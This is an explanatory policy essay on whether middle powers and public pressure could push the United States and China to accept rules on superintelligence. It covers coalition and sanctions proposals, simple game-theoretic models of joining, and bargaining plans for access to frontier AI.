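# Whether public pressure and the weight of other countries can counterbalance the United States and China in governing superintelligence

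## What is being asked, and how power over AI is distributed

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Researchers do not agree that any such system exists, but several companies say they are trying to build one, and the most advanced of them are American or Chinese. Governing superintelligence would mean deciding, through laws, treaties or looser agreements, whether anyone may build it and, if so, who and on what conditions. The US and Chinese governments hold most of the legal authority over these companies, although nearly four-fifths of the world's people live under other governments.

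Whether those people can have a say depends on two claims. The first is that the other countries, meaning all states except the United States and China, could together force those two to accept rules. The second is that popular demand for restraint could grow strong enough to change what governments do. Advocates often treat these claims as one when they appeal to "the world" or "humanity", but the claims describe different mechanisms, and evidence for one is seldom evidence for the other.

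### Pressure from outside and pressure from within

Outside pressure comes from other governments and can work without American or Chinese citizens changing their minds about AI. A group of governments warns the United States or China that it will lose something it values, such as a market, a component or cooperation on security, unless it accepts certain rules. For this to work, the threatened loss must be large, and the group must stay united and endure its own losses for longer than the target can endure the threatened one.

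Inside pressure is the pressure a population puts on its own government through elections, protests, lawsuits and lobbying. Its strength depends on salience, which is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act, and on responsiveness, which is how much policy changes when public opinion does. If most people tell pollsters they fear AI but vote based on food prices, they put very little pressure on their government over AI.

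How people can influence the governance of superintelligence depends on where they live. German voters, for example, cannot vote out an American president and can only ask their own government to press the American one. In most of the world, public pressure therefore affects superintelligence only if a government turns it into pressure on the United States or China. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, and only the voters among them can vote out the government with authority over most developers of frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. China's citizens, over a sixth of the world's population, have no competitive national elections, and any influence they have depends on how the ruling party reads public opinion.

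### Leverage, and what could end it

Leverage is the ability to change another state's choice by withholding something it needs or imposing something it wants to avoid. It depends on more than size. A large economy that sells the United States only what it can buy elsewhere has less leverage than a small one that controls a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain with few suppliers and no quick substitute.

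The United States used leverage of this kind over AI itself in June 2026. Anthropic, an American developer, had extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government directed it to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026) treats the episode as a reminder of how far access to frontier AI depends on American decisions. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Americans lost access too, because Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time and so suspended the models for every user until the government lifted the controls.

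Middle powers have the most reason to worry about such decisions and the most means to respond to them. These are countries other than the United States and China with notable economic, industrial or diplomatic weight, such as Germany, Japan, India, Canada, South Korea and Brazil. Brookings warns that by relying on American or Chinese AI, they could keep their formal sovereignty but lose practical control of the systems their societies depend on.

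Superintelligence could make that loss permanent if it conferred a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all others and keep doing so. Nobody knows whether it would, but the belief that it might is enough to change the bargaining. A leader that expects to gain such an advantage will put up with heavy sanctions to reach it. Other countries would have to use their leverage before anyone gets there, because a state with a decisive strategic advantage would no longer need what they could withhold.

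### Who holds what

The table below compares the United States and China with all other countries. The shares of population, exports and output at purchasing-power parity come from the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) *Statistical Appendix* (2026). The shares of output at market exchange rates are American output of about $30.8 trillion and Chinese output of about $19.6 trillion, each divided by the world total of $118.2 trillion in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). The computing shares come from *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. The American and Chinese model counts come from *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, and the South Korean count and the investment figures come from Brookings. The other countries' shares are calculated by subtracting the American and Chinese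 shares from the total.

| | United States | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population, 2025 | 4.3% | 17.5% | 78.2% |
| GDP at market exchange rates, 2025 | 26% | 17% | 57% |
| GDP at purchasing-power parity, 2025 | 14.6% | 19.6% | 65.8% |
| Exports of goods and services, 2025 | 9.9% | 11.7% | 78.4% |
| AI computing capacity, by location, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 59 | 35 | at least 8 (South Korea) |
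| Private AI investment, 2025 | about $286 billion | $12.4 billion | not in this comparison |

Output measured at market exchange rates shows what an economy can buy on world markets. Purchasing-power parity corrects for lower prices in poorer countries and is closer to how much people produce and consume. The lower, market-rate figure of 57% is the better guide to leverage, because a company deciding whether it can afford to lose a foreign market looks at the revenue in dollars.

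Definitions matter most for computing capacity, the stock of specialised chips that train and run AI models. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*, an essay from early 2026, put the United States and China at around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity. That matches an older estimate by Epoch AI, which in May 2025 gave the United States about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China 15%. Epoch AI's newer figures for the two countries add up to 82%, but this does not show that other countries are catching up, because the newer figures are based on customs records and the older ones on a count of known clusters. Customs records may also miss some smuggled chips, which by Epoch AI's median estimate made up roughly a third of China's total computing capacity through 2025.

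A chip's location also does not determine who controls it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can use many of these systems remotely through cloud services. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Some of their data centres are abroad. Host governments can tax these sites, regulate them or deny them electricity, but cannot easily use the chips for their own purposes. The 18% in the table therefore probably overstates the share that the other countries control.

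The model counts are even rougher. For 2024, the European Council on Foreign Relations counted 73 leading models from the United States and China together and 13 from everyone else. For 2025, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) at first listed 50 American models, 30 Chinese and 5 South Korean. The figures are now 59, 35 and 8, probably because the compilers kept adding entries, so a rise from one year's edition to the next may reflect better record-keeping. These tallies also give a modest national model the same weight as the best system in the world, which makes countries behind the frontier look stronger than they are.

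China's $12.4 billion is the least reliable number in the table because it leaves out much state-directed funding. Quartz's account of the Stanford report notes that government guidance funds make China's real total significantly larger. No similar adjustment would do much to close the gap for other countries. In July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven large AI computing centres, with up to €10 billion of public money and a target of at least €20 billion from private investors. Brookings compares this with the more than $700 billion that five American companies may spend on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI. If the European programme meets its funding target, it will total about a twentieth of that amount.

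The United States and China are also far from equal. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as its American rival Nvidia in 2026. It also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Yet even with much less hardware, China's best model trailed the best American one by only 2.7 percentage points in March 2026, on the performance measure that Quartz reports. A threat that would hurt one country might barely affect the other, which is a problem for any plan that needs both to give way.

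### Why weight is not yet power

Countries other than the United States and China have most of the world's people, more than half of its economic output and over three-quarters of its exports, but less than a fifth of its computing capacity and a small minority of its AI models. They would write the rules if power over AI depended on population or output, but would have almost no say if it depended on chips and models. The dispute is over how far they can use their population and economic size to gain influence over AI.

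The answer depends partly on who the other countries are. The rich ones, such as Germany and Japan, produce about a quarter of world output at purchasing-power parity and have less than a tenth of the world's people. Developing countries other than China produce about 40% of output and have more than two-thirds of the people, with 18% in India alone. The rich group has most of the exports and industrial technology. An agreement with an activation threshold, meaning that its obligations begin only once countries with a set share of world GDP and population have signed, would generally need both groups.

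Trade may give other countries some leverage over the United States and China. The two account for more than three-quarters of net import demand for computer chips and other AI-related equipment, according to IMF findings reported in The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). They buy much of what they need from other countries, including from chip and memory suppliers in Asia. But the suppliers also depend on these sales. On the day of that report, a sell-off in AI-related shares took 5.5% off South Korea's main stock index. A government that blocked sales to the AI industry would inflict that kind of loss on its own economy.

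### Three things "governing" could mean

The pressure needed depends on what the United States and China would have to accept. Proposals for governing AI fall into three levels, and a coalition strong enough to secure one may be far too weak to secure another.

Rules on use govern what people and organisations may do with AI systems, such as whether a hospital may let one diagnose patients or a utility may let one run its power grid. A state can make such rules within its own borders without any concession from Washington or Beijing, provided its market is large enough that suppliers would rather comply than leave. Europe's market is large enough. Brookings, otherwise critical of European policy, accepts that access to it has changed the behaviour of large American technology companies. But these rules don't cover the development of AI in other countries, so a Japanese law on AI in hospitals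 would not apply to a model still being trained in Texas.

Safety duties apply earlier, to the companies that develop AI. They could require a company to test a model for dangerous abilities, admit outside inspectors, report accidents or protect the model from theft. The government where a developer is based is best placed to enforce them, which makes pressure from within the United States especially valuable. Other countries can make the same duties a condition of sale, but that covers only the products a company wants to sell them, not the systems it keeps for its own research or supplies to its country's military. Foreign regulators would also start with little information. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basics such as the size of the training data or the duration of training for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Meeting safety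 duties takes time and money and reduces secrecy, but a developer can keep building and may keep its lead, so a government can accept them without giving up its ambitions.

A halt to superintelligence would require the United States and China to give up their ambitions to build systems above some level of capability. Every other state able to build such systems would have to stop too, and each country would need a way to check on the others. Partial compliance is worth much less here than with other demands, such as rules on use. If nine in ten hospitals obey a rule on how they use AI, most patients are safer, but if only one of the two leaders halts, the danger remains and that country falls behind. A leader that expects a decisive strategic advantage from winning would therefore resist a one-sided halt more than any other demand. It might accept a mutual halt more readily if it feared a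 rival's victory, or losing control of the system, more than it valued its own chance of winning. Other countries would then need to put less pressure on the leaders and do more to help them negotiate an agreement.

Few of them are currently asking for anything so ambitious. The European Council on Foreign Relations judged in early 2026 that most middle powers had little interest in joint AI governance and put innovation first, citing Japan's innovation-focused AI law and India's light-touch approach. It advised the European Union to partner with them on developing AI and leave regulation for later. That judgement predates the June cut-off of American models, which gave these governments a new grievance over losing access to frontier AI. But a government that wants surer access to the most capable models would not obviously support stopping their development.

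## The argument that other countries could force a halt together

Most governments outside the United States and China are not asking for a halt to superintelligence. The argument for forcing a halt starts with the claim that these governments have misjudged where the race is heading. Alex Amadori and Gabriel Alfour, who write about the risks of advanced AI, helped develop this argument in a late 2025 proposal for a binding agreement among middle powers. The agreement would aim to stop every state, including the United States and China, from developing superintelligence. It would start without American or Chinese consent, and its members would use economic pressure, and in extreme cases the threat of force, to obtain that consent.

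### The Vassal's Wager

The diagnosis comes from an earlier paper by the same group, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), on what states would do without an international agreement to prevent dangerous AI development. Its reasoning is that once AI systems can do the main work of AI research, the country with the best AI also improves its AI fastest, so its lead keeps growing until it has a decisive strategic advantage. The United States and China would both foresee this and race to get there first.

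Such a race could end in three ways. One country wins and dominates the world permanently. A country that sees it is about to lose attacks the leader's AI programme and starts a major war. Or the developers lose control of their systems, and humanity dies out or permanently loses power over its future. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how a victory could turn international anarchy, meaning a world with no authority above states, into a hierarchy.

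Middle powers can do little about this alone. They lack the computing capacity to compete. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could withhold parts of the supply chain, but the 2025 paper predicts that the United States and China would build domestic replacements in "a handful of years". The few middle powers with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them if research crossed a red line. The paper calls such red lines "hazy and terminal", because nobody could define precisely which research would trigger a nuclear strike, and they could not try a milder strike first.

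A middle power's remaining option is to ally with one of the two leaders, hoping that this patron wins and later respects its ally's sovereignty. The paper calls this strategy the Vassal's Wager. For it to succeed, the patron has to reach superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a war with its rival and then choose restraint when nobody can compel it. If, purely for illustration, each of these has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is about 24%.

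The last condition looks doubtful even without superintelligence. In March 2025 President Trump told Congress that the United States would get Greenland "one way or the other", and he refused to rule out military or economic force against Denmark, a NATO ally. Denmark committed about $6 billion to defence in the Arctic and North Atlantic that year (Adl and Williams, 2026, *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*). Denmark could still offer or refuse cooperation that Washington valued, which a vassal of a state with superintelligence could not do.

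A government could accept all of this and still take the wager. A 24% chance of a good outcome is poor, but it is better than a coalition with a 10% chance of success, and allies get American protection in the meantime. The diagnosis is also weaker if the feedback loop is slow. The 2025 paper covers a scenario in which AI progress levels off before AI can automate its own research, though its forecasts for that scenario are much less certain. It still expects middle powers to lose diplomatic leverage, because American and Chinese companies would automate large parts of their economies. Their bargaining position gets worse with time in both scenarios, which is the main reason for acting early.

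### From trade controls to self-defence

Members of the proposed agreement would first give up superintelligence and accept checks on their own AI research. The proposal leaves the rules for those checks to other work, such as the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), and focuses on how to pressure states that refuse to join.

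Members would first put pressure on non-members through trade, by ending exports of AI-related hardware and software to them and restricting imports of their AI services. The export controls would slow down AI programmes outside the agreement, and the import restrictions would reduce the revenue that funds them. Both would also make membership more attractive, since members could keep trading with one another. The proposal cites the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents for treating non-members differently.

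These controls would hurt the members' economies too. A German manufacturer could no longer buy an American AI service that its competitors in Texas use. The American cut-off of Mythos and Fable in June 2026 weakens this objection somewhat, because it showed that foreign customers can lose access even if their countries haven't joined a coalition. But a government that fears occasional interruptions may still be unwilling to give up access permanently.

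If a non-member pursued increasingly dangerous research, members would escalate from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally full economic isolation. The agreement would set red lines for AI research in advance and tie a countermeasure to each. These graduated penalties address the problem with nuclear threats. A government that doubts whether its opponents would go to war over a training run may still believe they would ban a category of chip exports, and it can change course before the next penalty.

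The strongest measure would be to claim a right of self-defence. Members would declare the most dangerous AI research an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, so that they could lawfully use force against it in extreme cases. That would stretch existing law a long way, because the United Nations Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. The proposal's justification is that AI differs from nuclear weapons. Two nuclear powers can deter each other indefinitely because each can destroy the other. If superintelligence gives the first state to build it an unassailable lead, other states could not deter it, and any that waited to be attacked would be unable to defend themselves.

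All members would impose each penalty together, which the proposal calls "escalation in unison". This makes the threat more predictable and spreads the target's retaliation across the membership. It also requires a way to decide that somebody has crossed a red line, probably on incomplete evidence about a secret programme. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) models a similar choice for a coalition that shares a nuclear deterrent. If nearly every member must consent before the coalition acts, its threats lose credibility, but if very few members can trigger a response, one government's mistake may start an escalation. For a hypothetical coalition of four, majority rule usually balanced these risks best. A coalition of thirty or more, with very different exposure to American and Chinese retaliation, would find it harder to agree on any rule.

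### Who would have to sign

Under the proposal, these obligations would take effect only once the signatories accounted for at least 20% of world GDP and at least 20% of world population. Until then, early signatories would lose nothing and provoke little hostility, and other countries would see from each new signature that the coalition was possible. The coalition could reach the threshold without the United States or China.

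The obvious founders are rich countries with close ties to one another. The table gives approximate shares for 2025, calculated from rounded national figures, with GDP at market exchange rates.

| | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 18% | 5.5% |
| Japan | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| United Kingdom | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| Canada | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| South Korea | 1.6% | 0.6% |
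| Australia | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| **These six together** | **about 30%** | **about 9%** |
| India | 3.5% | 18% |
| **The six and India** | **about 34%** | **about 27%** |

The six easily meet the GDP requirement. The European Union nearly meets it alone, since its GDP at current prices is larger than China's, as Asialink's *The promise of a middle-power alliance* points out. Measuring GDP at purchasing-power parity would probably not change the result, because rich countries other than the United States still produce about a quarter of world output by that measure.

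The six countries have roughly 760 million people, nearly 900 million short of the required 1.65 billion or so. Adding India alone would close the gap. Without India, the coalition would need at least four more countries. Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil together have about 990 million people, but no three of them have enough. Adding only Brazil would bring the coalition to about 12% of the world's population.

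This gives India a near-veto over a quick start. CEPS's *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and why this has become a global necessity* (2026) describes India and Brazil as swing states within BRICS, which also includes China and Russia, and says that any middle-power initiative should aim to appeal to the large democracies of the developing world. India has so far preferred light regulation of AI, and it could demand major concessions for signing, such as guaranteed access to chips. The founders could avoid making these concessions by lowering the population requirement to 9%. But they would then be a group of rich countries asking poorer ones to give up a technology, which would make it harder to recruit the rest.

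Reaching the threshold would also be weak evidence that the coalition could win. A coalition with exactly 20% of world GDP would have a smaller economy than the United States and a slightly larger one than China. Even the six and India together would have about a third of world output, and much of that depends on trade with the two countries they would be threatening. A coalition of every country except the United States and China would have 57% of world GDP and 78% of world population. The United States and China have the other 43% of GDP and nearly 22% of population, so they could activate the agreement by themselves if they both wanted it.

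### One state's decision to join

Each government has to decide whether membership is worth the retaliation it would bring. Adl and Williams describe the same difficulty inside NATO. Most members may privately believe that the strongest ally should not coerce a weaker one, yet each would rather someone else confront it and face the consequences. They treat this as an assurance game, in which a state wants to take part only once a critical mass of others does.

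A small model with invented numbers shows how this would work for a halt. Imagine twenty identical middle powers. Each values a successful halt at 100 units, and each member raises the chance of success by 4 percentage points, so joining is worth 4 units to the state that joins. The leaders retaliate with a total cost of 50 units, which members share equally. Every existing member also imposes trade restrictions that cost each outsider 0.25 units, and a state escapes these by joining. If *n* states are already members, another one gains by joining when:

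4 + 0.25*n* > 50 / (*n* + 1)

| Existing members | Gain from joining | Share of retaliation | Does the next state join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 50.0 | No |
| 4 | 5.0 | 10.0 | No |
| 7 | 5.75 | 6.25 | No |
| 8 | 6.0 | 5.6 | Yes |
| 12 | 7.0 | 3.8 | Yes |
| 19 | 8.75 | 2.5 | Yes |

No country wants to join first, although everyone would be better off if all twenty joined. Each would then give up 2.5 units for an 80% chance of something worth 100. The critical mass is eight members. Below that the coalition falls apart, and above it each new member makes joining less burdensome for the next. Much of this depends on the trade restrictions, without which a country would join only after twelve others had. The restrictions would lead even a government that saw no danger in superintelligence to join once there were fourteen members, simply to escape them.

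With an activation threshold of nine, obligations begin only with the ninth signature, so the first eight states risk nothing by signing. The ninth then chooses between no coalition and one with a 36% chance of success, in which it would bear 5.6 units of retaliation, so it should sign. A threshold of five would fail because each member would bear 10 units of retaliation but lose only 5 by leaving.

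Whether the proposed threshold of 20% of world GDP is high enough depends on whether it corresponds to nine members in this model or five, which in turn depends on how much retaliation the leaders would inflict. The model also understates the coalition's difficulties. It leaves out what members lose by banning their own exports, which would be a great deal for South Korea's chip industry. It also treats states as identical, whereas losing the European Union would remove more than half of the coalition's combined GDP, even if India had joined.

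### When one leader gains by joining

The proposal's most ambitious claim is that a growing coalition could draw in the United States and China themselves. As more countries join, staying outside becomes more damaging, until either of the two could seriously harm the other by joining. If every other country had signed and China then did too, the United States would face a bloc with 74% of world GDP. If the United States joined instead, China would face one with 83%. Neither would want to be left outside alone, so the two might stop racing each other and compete to join. Once one joined, the other would probably follow, provided this happened early enough.

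For a coalition to force a halt, a leading country must prefer halting to its own chances in the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a formal model of two rival powers, finds that a moratorium serves a state's own interest when the expected harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence is greater than the expected benefit of supremacy. According to the paper, the room for such an agreement is limited today, though there are signs that this is beginning to change. Penalties from a coalition could create more room, because they reduce what a country gains by racing even if it wins.

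The country that is behind has more reason to move first towards a halt. If China thought it had a one-in-five chance of winning, it would give up much less by halting than the United States would if it put its own chance at four in five. China might rate its chances that low because it has far fewer AI chips, but it might rate them higher because the gap between the best American and Chinese models is small.

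The difficulty is getting the second leader to stop. Once China had stopped, the United States would lose its best argument for racing, because it would no longer have a rival to fear. But it would also be almost certain to win if it carried on, and the coalition's penalties would have to outweigh that temptation. China could instead join on condition that the United States does the same. The middle powers would then be brokering a deal between the two leaders, and the halt would depend on both leaders' consent.

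### Picking members off one by one

When the proposal's summary appeared on LessWrong, an online forum for discussing AI and rationality, one reader objected that members would not face retaliation together, because the United States could deal with them separately and offer some of them incentives to leave early. The reader added that China has its own methods.

Suppose that, in the numerical model, Washington threatens to inflict 10 units of retaliation on whichever state is about to join, instead of spreading 50 over the whole coalition. The most that any state gains by joining is 8.75 units, so this threat, a fifth of the original, keeps every state from joining, however many members there already are. Promises can work too. *First They Came for the Others* (2026) models an aggressor facing two potential victims and finds that a neutrality treaty with one country makes that country less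 likely to help the other. The treaty reassures the country that it will not be next, and may also give it more to lose by joining the fight. A bilateral deal that guaranteed Japan access to American AI could likewise make Japan less willing to stand by Canada.

Amadori agreed that this was a good point. He said the first version of the proposal had not dealt with it for lack of time, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. *First They Came for the Others* supports the idea in principle, since a collective-defence treaty that punishes a country for refusing to help has the opposite effect to a neutrality treaty. In the numerical example, a member of a nine-state coalition loses 6 units by leaving, so an exit penalty of more than 4 would keep it in despite a threat of 10. But governments would know about the penalty before signing, and one that doubted it could resist Washington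 would have a new reason to stay out.

Compensation looks more promising. If nine members divided the 10 units of targeted damage between them, each would pay about 1.1 and the threatened state could afford to stay. But such payments are hard to arrange between governments. *Bystander on the Fence* (2026), which models sanctions in a world with several large economies, notes that direct transfers may not be available and that coalitions may have to use less efficient substitutes, such as tariff relief for one another. Tariff relief would not help much against a threat to withdraw military protection, because Japan and South Korea could not replace that protection with cheaper exports.

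Amadori relies more on leaders' conviction than on penalties. He concedes that shallow motives would be easy to break, but argues that a country would be hard to tempt if its leaders believed that even the best outcome of the race was an all-powerful United States effectively dismantling their state. He is probably right about leaders who firmly believe this. But the coalition would need such leaders in many countries at once, and their successors would have to agree with them after the next election.

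### A leader that will bear any cost

Timing is a more serious problem. The same reader argued that if American or Chinese leaders believed superintelligence was two to five years away, they would accept enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive advantage. The proposal relies on diplomatic and economic pressure if the coalition forms early, but concedes that even complete isolation may not be enough once a leader thinks victory is close.

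In the numerical model, stubborn leaders reduce how much each new member adds to the coalition's chance of success. If each adds 1 percentage point instead of 4, the critical mass rises from eight members to twelve. A coalition could still form, but even with all twenty states in it, its chance of success would be only one in five. Its trade restrictions would hold it together long after it could no longer force a halt.

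Amadori called the objection reasonable and said it was the reason for including stronger measures, such as the right of self-defence. He wrote that he would be surprised if the coalition formed fast enough never to need its penalties. In less favourable cases, he expects severe economic measures to slow the leaders' programmes and give middle powers time to take military deterrence more seriously.

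That reply reduces the economic plan to a way of gaining time, and the 2025 paper suggests the plan would not gain much, because the leaders would replace foreign suppliers within a few years. The reply also does not resolve a problem of timing. Middle powers are most likely to accept the burdens of this agreement when they have strong evidence that superintelligence is near. But Washington and Beijing would have the same evidence, and probably better, which would make them less willing to stop. The plan needs governments outside the race to become convinced of the danger well before those inside it are convinced of how much they could gain by winning, and nothing in the coalition's economics would bring that about.

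### The danger of war

If economic pressure fails, the coalition has only force left, which a halt is meant to prevent. One of the three endings in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* is a war that begins when a country attacks a rival's AI programme. A coalition that claimed the right to launch such an attack would be preparing for the war it was trying to avoid.

The case for this part of the plan is that war is already likely. According to the 2025 paper, a leader that is about to lose the race will be tempted to strike whether or not middle powers have signed anything, so an earlier, clear warning from many countries might reduce the risk. Amadori thinks military deterrence by middle powers has "a good chance of being effective". The earlier paper found deterrence by individual nuclear-armed middle powers "exceedingly shaky", because their red lines would be unclear and a strike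 could not be partial. Acting together makes the threat larger and the economic steps before it more gradual, but the final step is no less vague, and few of the likely founders could attack American or Chinese territory.

A threat of force might also make the research harder to monitor. The 2025 paper points out that rivals will realise they are losing only if they can see or predict the leader's progress. A government that expected an attack on its data centres would have strong reason to disperse and hide them, and the coalition could not then tell whether its red lines had been crossed. Some middle powers might decide that acquiring their own weapons of mass destruction was safer than relying on a coalition, particularly if they feared foreign domination more than human extinction. Such weapons could cost less than a national AI industry, and they would not require a government to share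 decisions with thirty others.

A government would first have to propose the agreement to others and keep defending it under American and Chinese pressure. The activation threshold protects countries that sign early but offers little protection to the government that organises them. Alfour has written that a single G20 country could once conceivably have made a ban on superintelligence its priority and led the effort alone. He now considers that combination of independence and leadership close to inconceivable. When a reader suggested that political will comes and goes, he answered that it can also disappear permanently, leaving governments with no independent will to govern AI.

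## The argument that other countries can bargain but not compel

Few governments could lead a coalition against the United States and China, but many have something one of them wants to buy. Europe, Japan and South Korea, for example, supply chipmaking machines, memory chips and materials that the American AI industry depends on. Supporters of bargaining think governments should trade such goods for access to the best models, safety terms, and a guarantee that a state with superintelligence will leave them alone. They assume that the United States and China will keep building AI. Middle powers "do not control whether and how AI gets built", according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning*.

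Middle powers want guarantees because suppliers sometimes withdraw critical technology. In 2022 Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian warships lost their connection because Elon Musk had decided not to activate Starlink, his company's satellite internet service, in the area. Nearly four years later Planet Labs, an imaging company, withheld pictures of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone at the White House's request. Gupta (2026) concludes from such cases in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* that middle powers can choose how dependent to be but cannot end their dependence.

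### Forethought's two-stage plan

The most ambitious version of the bargain comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its plan is mainly for liberal democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Forethought expects American companies to build superintelligence, which could leave the United States producing as much as 99% of world output. But the United States is not certain to beat China, so it needs its allies' chips, factories and diplomatic support. Forethought proposes that the allies help it win and insist on access to frontier AI in return.

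In the first stage, middle powers keep as much economic and military weight as they can while AI improves rapidly. They demand access to AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. Forethought hopes this might be enough by itself, because AI creates value only in combination with factories, workers, expertise and trusted brands, and most of these are outside the United States. How much other countries gain would depend on how hard AI developers compete, since competition reduces the share of the value that developers keep. Suppose AI adds $10 trillion a year to world output, and 60% of what developers don't keep arises outside the United States. Other countries then gain $4.8 trillion a year if developers keep 20% of the total, and $1.2 trillion if they keep 80%.

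To secure access, middle powers would host data centres for American developers, buy large stakes in these companies and use so much AI that cutting them off would be expensive. They would also need an alternative supplier of frontier AI, and the only one is China. If Washington refused access and Beijing offered it, middle powers should be willing to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead, and to stop supporting the United States diplomatically and militarily. Forethought concedes that this is far outside what governments would consider today. Later, middle powers might demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States no longer needed their help and withdrew access.

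The second stage is a fallback for middle powers that see the United States heading for total dominance anyway. They would first demand a pause or slowdown. Forethought thinks Washington might refuse, since pausing has major drawbacks if the risk of losing control of AI is low, and somebody would eventually build superintelligence regardless. The middle powers should therefore also demand that superintelligence be designed to refuse to help attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still outgrow everyone else, but people elsewhere could be rich in absolute terms and live free of American interference.

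### When leverage is worth most

How much a government should pay for access to the best AI depends on how much better it is than the alternatives. In their Carnegie study, Winter-Levy and his co-authors call this gap between the best systems and cheap or open-source ones the "frontier premium". They combine it with the speed of AI progress to produce four scenarios. Fast progress with a large gap gives "Chokepoint World". The other combinations are "Transform or Die", "Tiered Access" and "Adopt for Advantage".

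In the Chokepoint World scenario, huge amounts of computing power produce dramatic improvements in AI, and developers learn to stop rivals from training cheaper models on the outputs of better ones. The United States keeps its lead in chips and pulls away from China. It then has the means and the motive to restrict its best systems, especially those with military uses. The Carnegie paper finds that a position at a supply-chain chokepoint is useful in almost every future, and most useful where AI most threatens a country's economic and political standing. Chokepoint World is such a future, and the paper suggests that this position may be some countries' best way to keep access to the best US systems.

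The premium is limited at present because open models have repeatedly caught up with the frontier within months. oiip's *The Great AI Game* calls this the main mechanism keeping the most advanced AI accessible to second-tier states. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), an interview with Tom Reed, the Carnegie fellow says he expects the lag, now about four months, to grow because of the feedback loop in AI research and because restricted access leaves followers with less to copy.

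In the threat Forethought describes, countries would turn to China by buying its AI and selling it the means to make more. A growing gap between American and Chinese models would weaken the threat to buy. In Chokepoint World, Chinese models are far behind, so a country that bought them would get much worse AI. Buying them is realistic mainly when the gap is small, which is also when losing American models matters least. The threat to sell China chips and machines would worry Washington far more, because China lacks computing power.

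Threatening to arm America's main rival would also provoke the harshest response. Leicht expects that even an attempt by allies to build their own frontier model could bring tariffs, reduced intelligence sharing and pressure over Ukraine. Carrying out the threat to arm the rival could also destroy the leverage behind it. The Bennett School (2026) recounts that South Korea developed its own suppliers after Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to it in 2019. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* proposes a milder threat, in which a bloc of middle powers would move to open models or European-designed chips if the United States restricted access. That threat is more credible but would hurt the United States much less.

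Even a successful switch to China would only be another Vassal's Wager, this time a bet on Beijing's restraint.

### Enough capacity to have a choice

Brookings rejects such threats, arguing that middle powers would invite the confrontation they need to avoid if they used their supply positions to apply pressure. It says they should instead build enough capacity of their own, and keep enough freedom to switch suppliers, that depending on others does not make them subordinate. Under this approach, which it calls "modular sovereignty", countries would pool what needs scale, such as computing centres and large training runs, and keep national control over how they use the results.

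Brookings would start with hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where control of a system can matter more than its price. Governments could pay for this from their existing purchasing budgets. Public authorities in the European Union buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works each year, and if they committed a fixed share of their spending in some categories to suppliers from member countries, those suppliers could borrow against the contracts. But a programme on the scale Brookings proposes would need several hundred billion dollars, and Brookings acknowledges that the most plausible public sources could provide only tens of billions.

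Even this cautious plan might anger Washington. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. According to Brookings, under the draft, recipients could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The letter was undated, and Reuters could not establish whether it would be sent. But its wording was broad enough to cover a club of middle powers that had nothing to do with China.

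The ECFR wants the European Union to start such a club with partners like Britain, Canada, India and Japan. Members would fund joint research into cheaper routes to frontier AI, share computing centres, and offer poorer countries an alternative to American and Chinese products. The ECFR prefers this to a special relationship with one superpower because, it argues, the United States has already used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) is more open to aligning with a superpower, which gives a country advanced AI quickly and without the cost of developing it, but leaves it exposed when that superpower's priorities change.

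Leicht estimates that a coalition seeking full independence would need roughly $500 billion over four years and about three million advanced chips to build a competitive frontier model, and that each six months of delay would add some $100 billion. Rich democracies could afford it, but he doubts that any treasury would currently pay for a speculative project without a business case. The United States could also block the chips. To get them, Leicht says, the coalition would have to threaten to divert Dutch chipmaking machines or South Korean memory, which is the kind of pressure that Brookings advises against.

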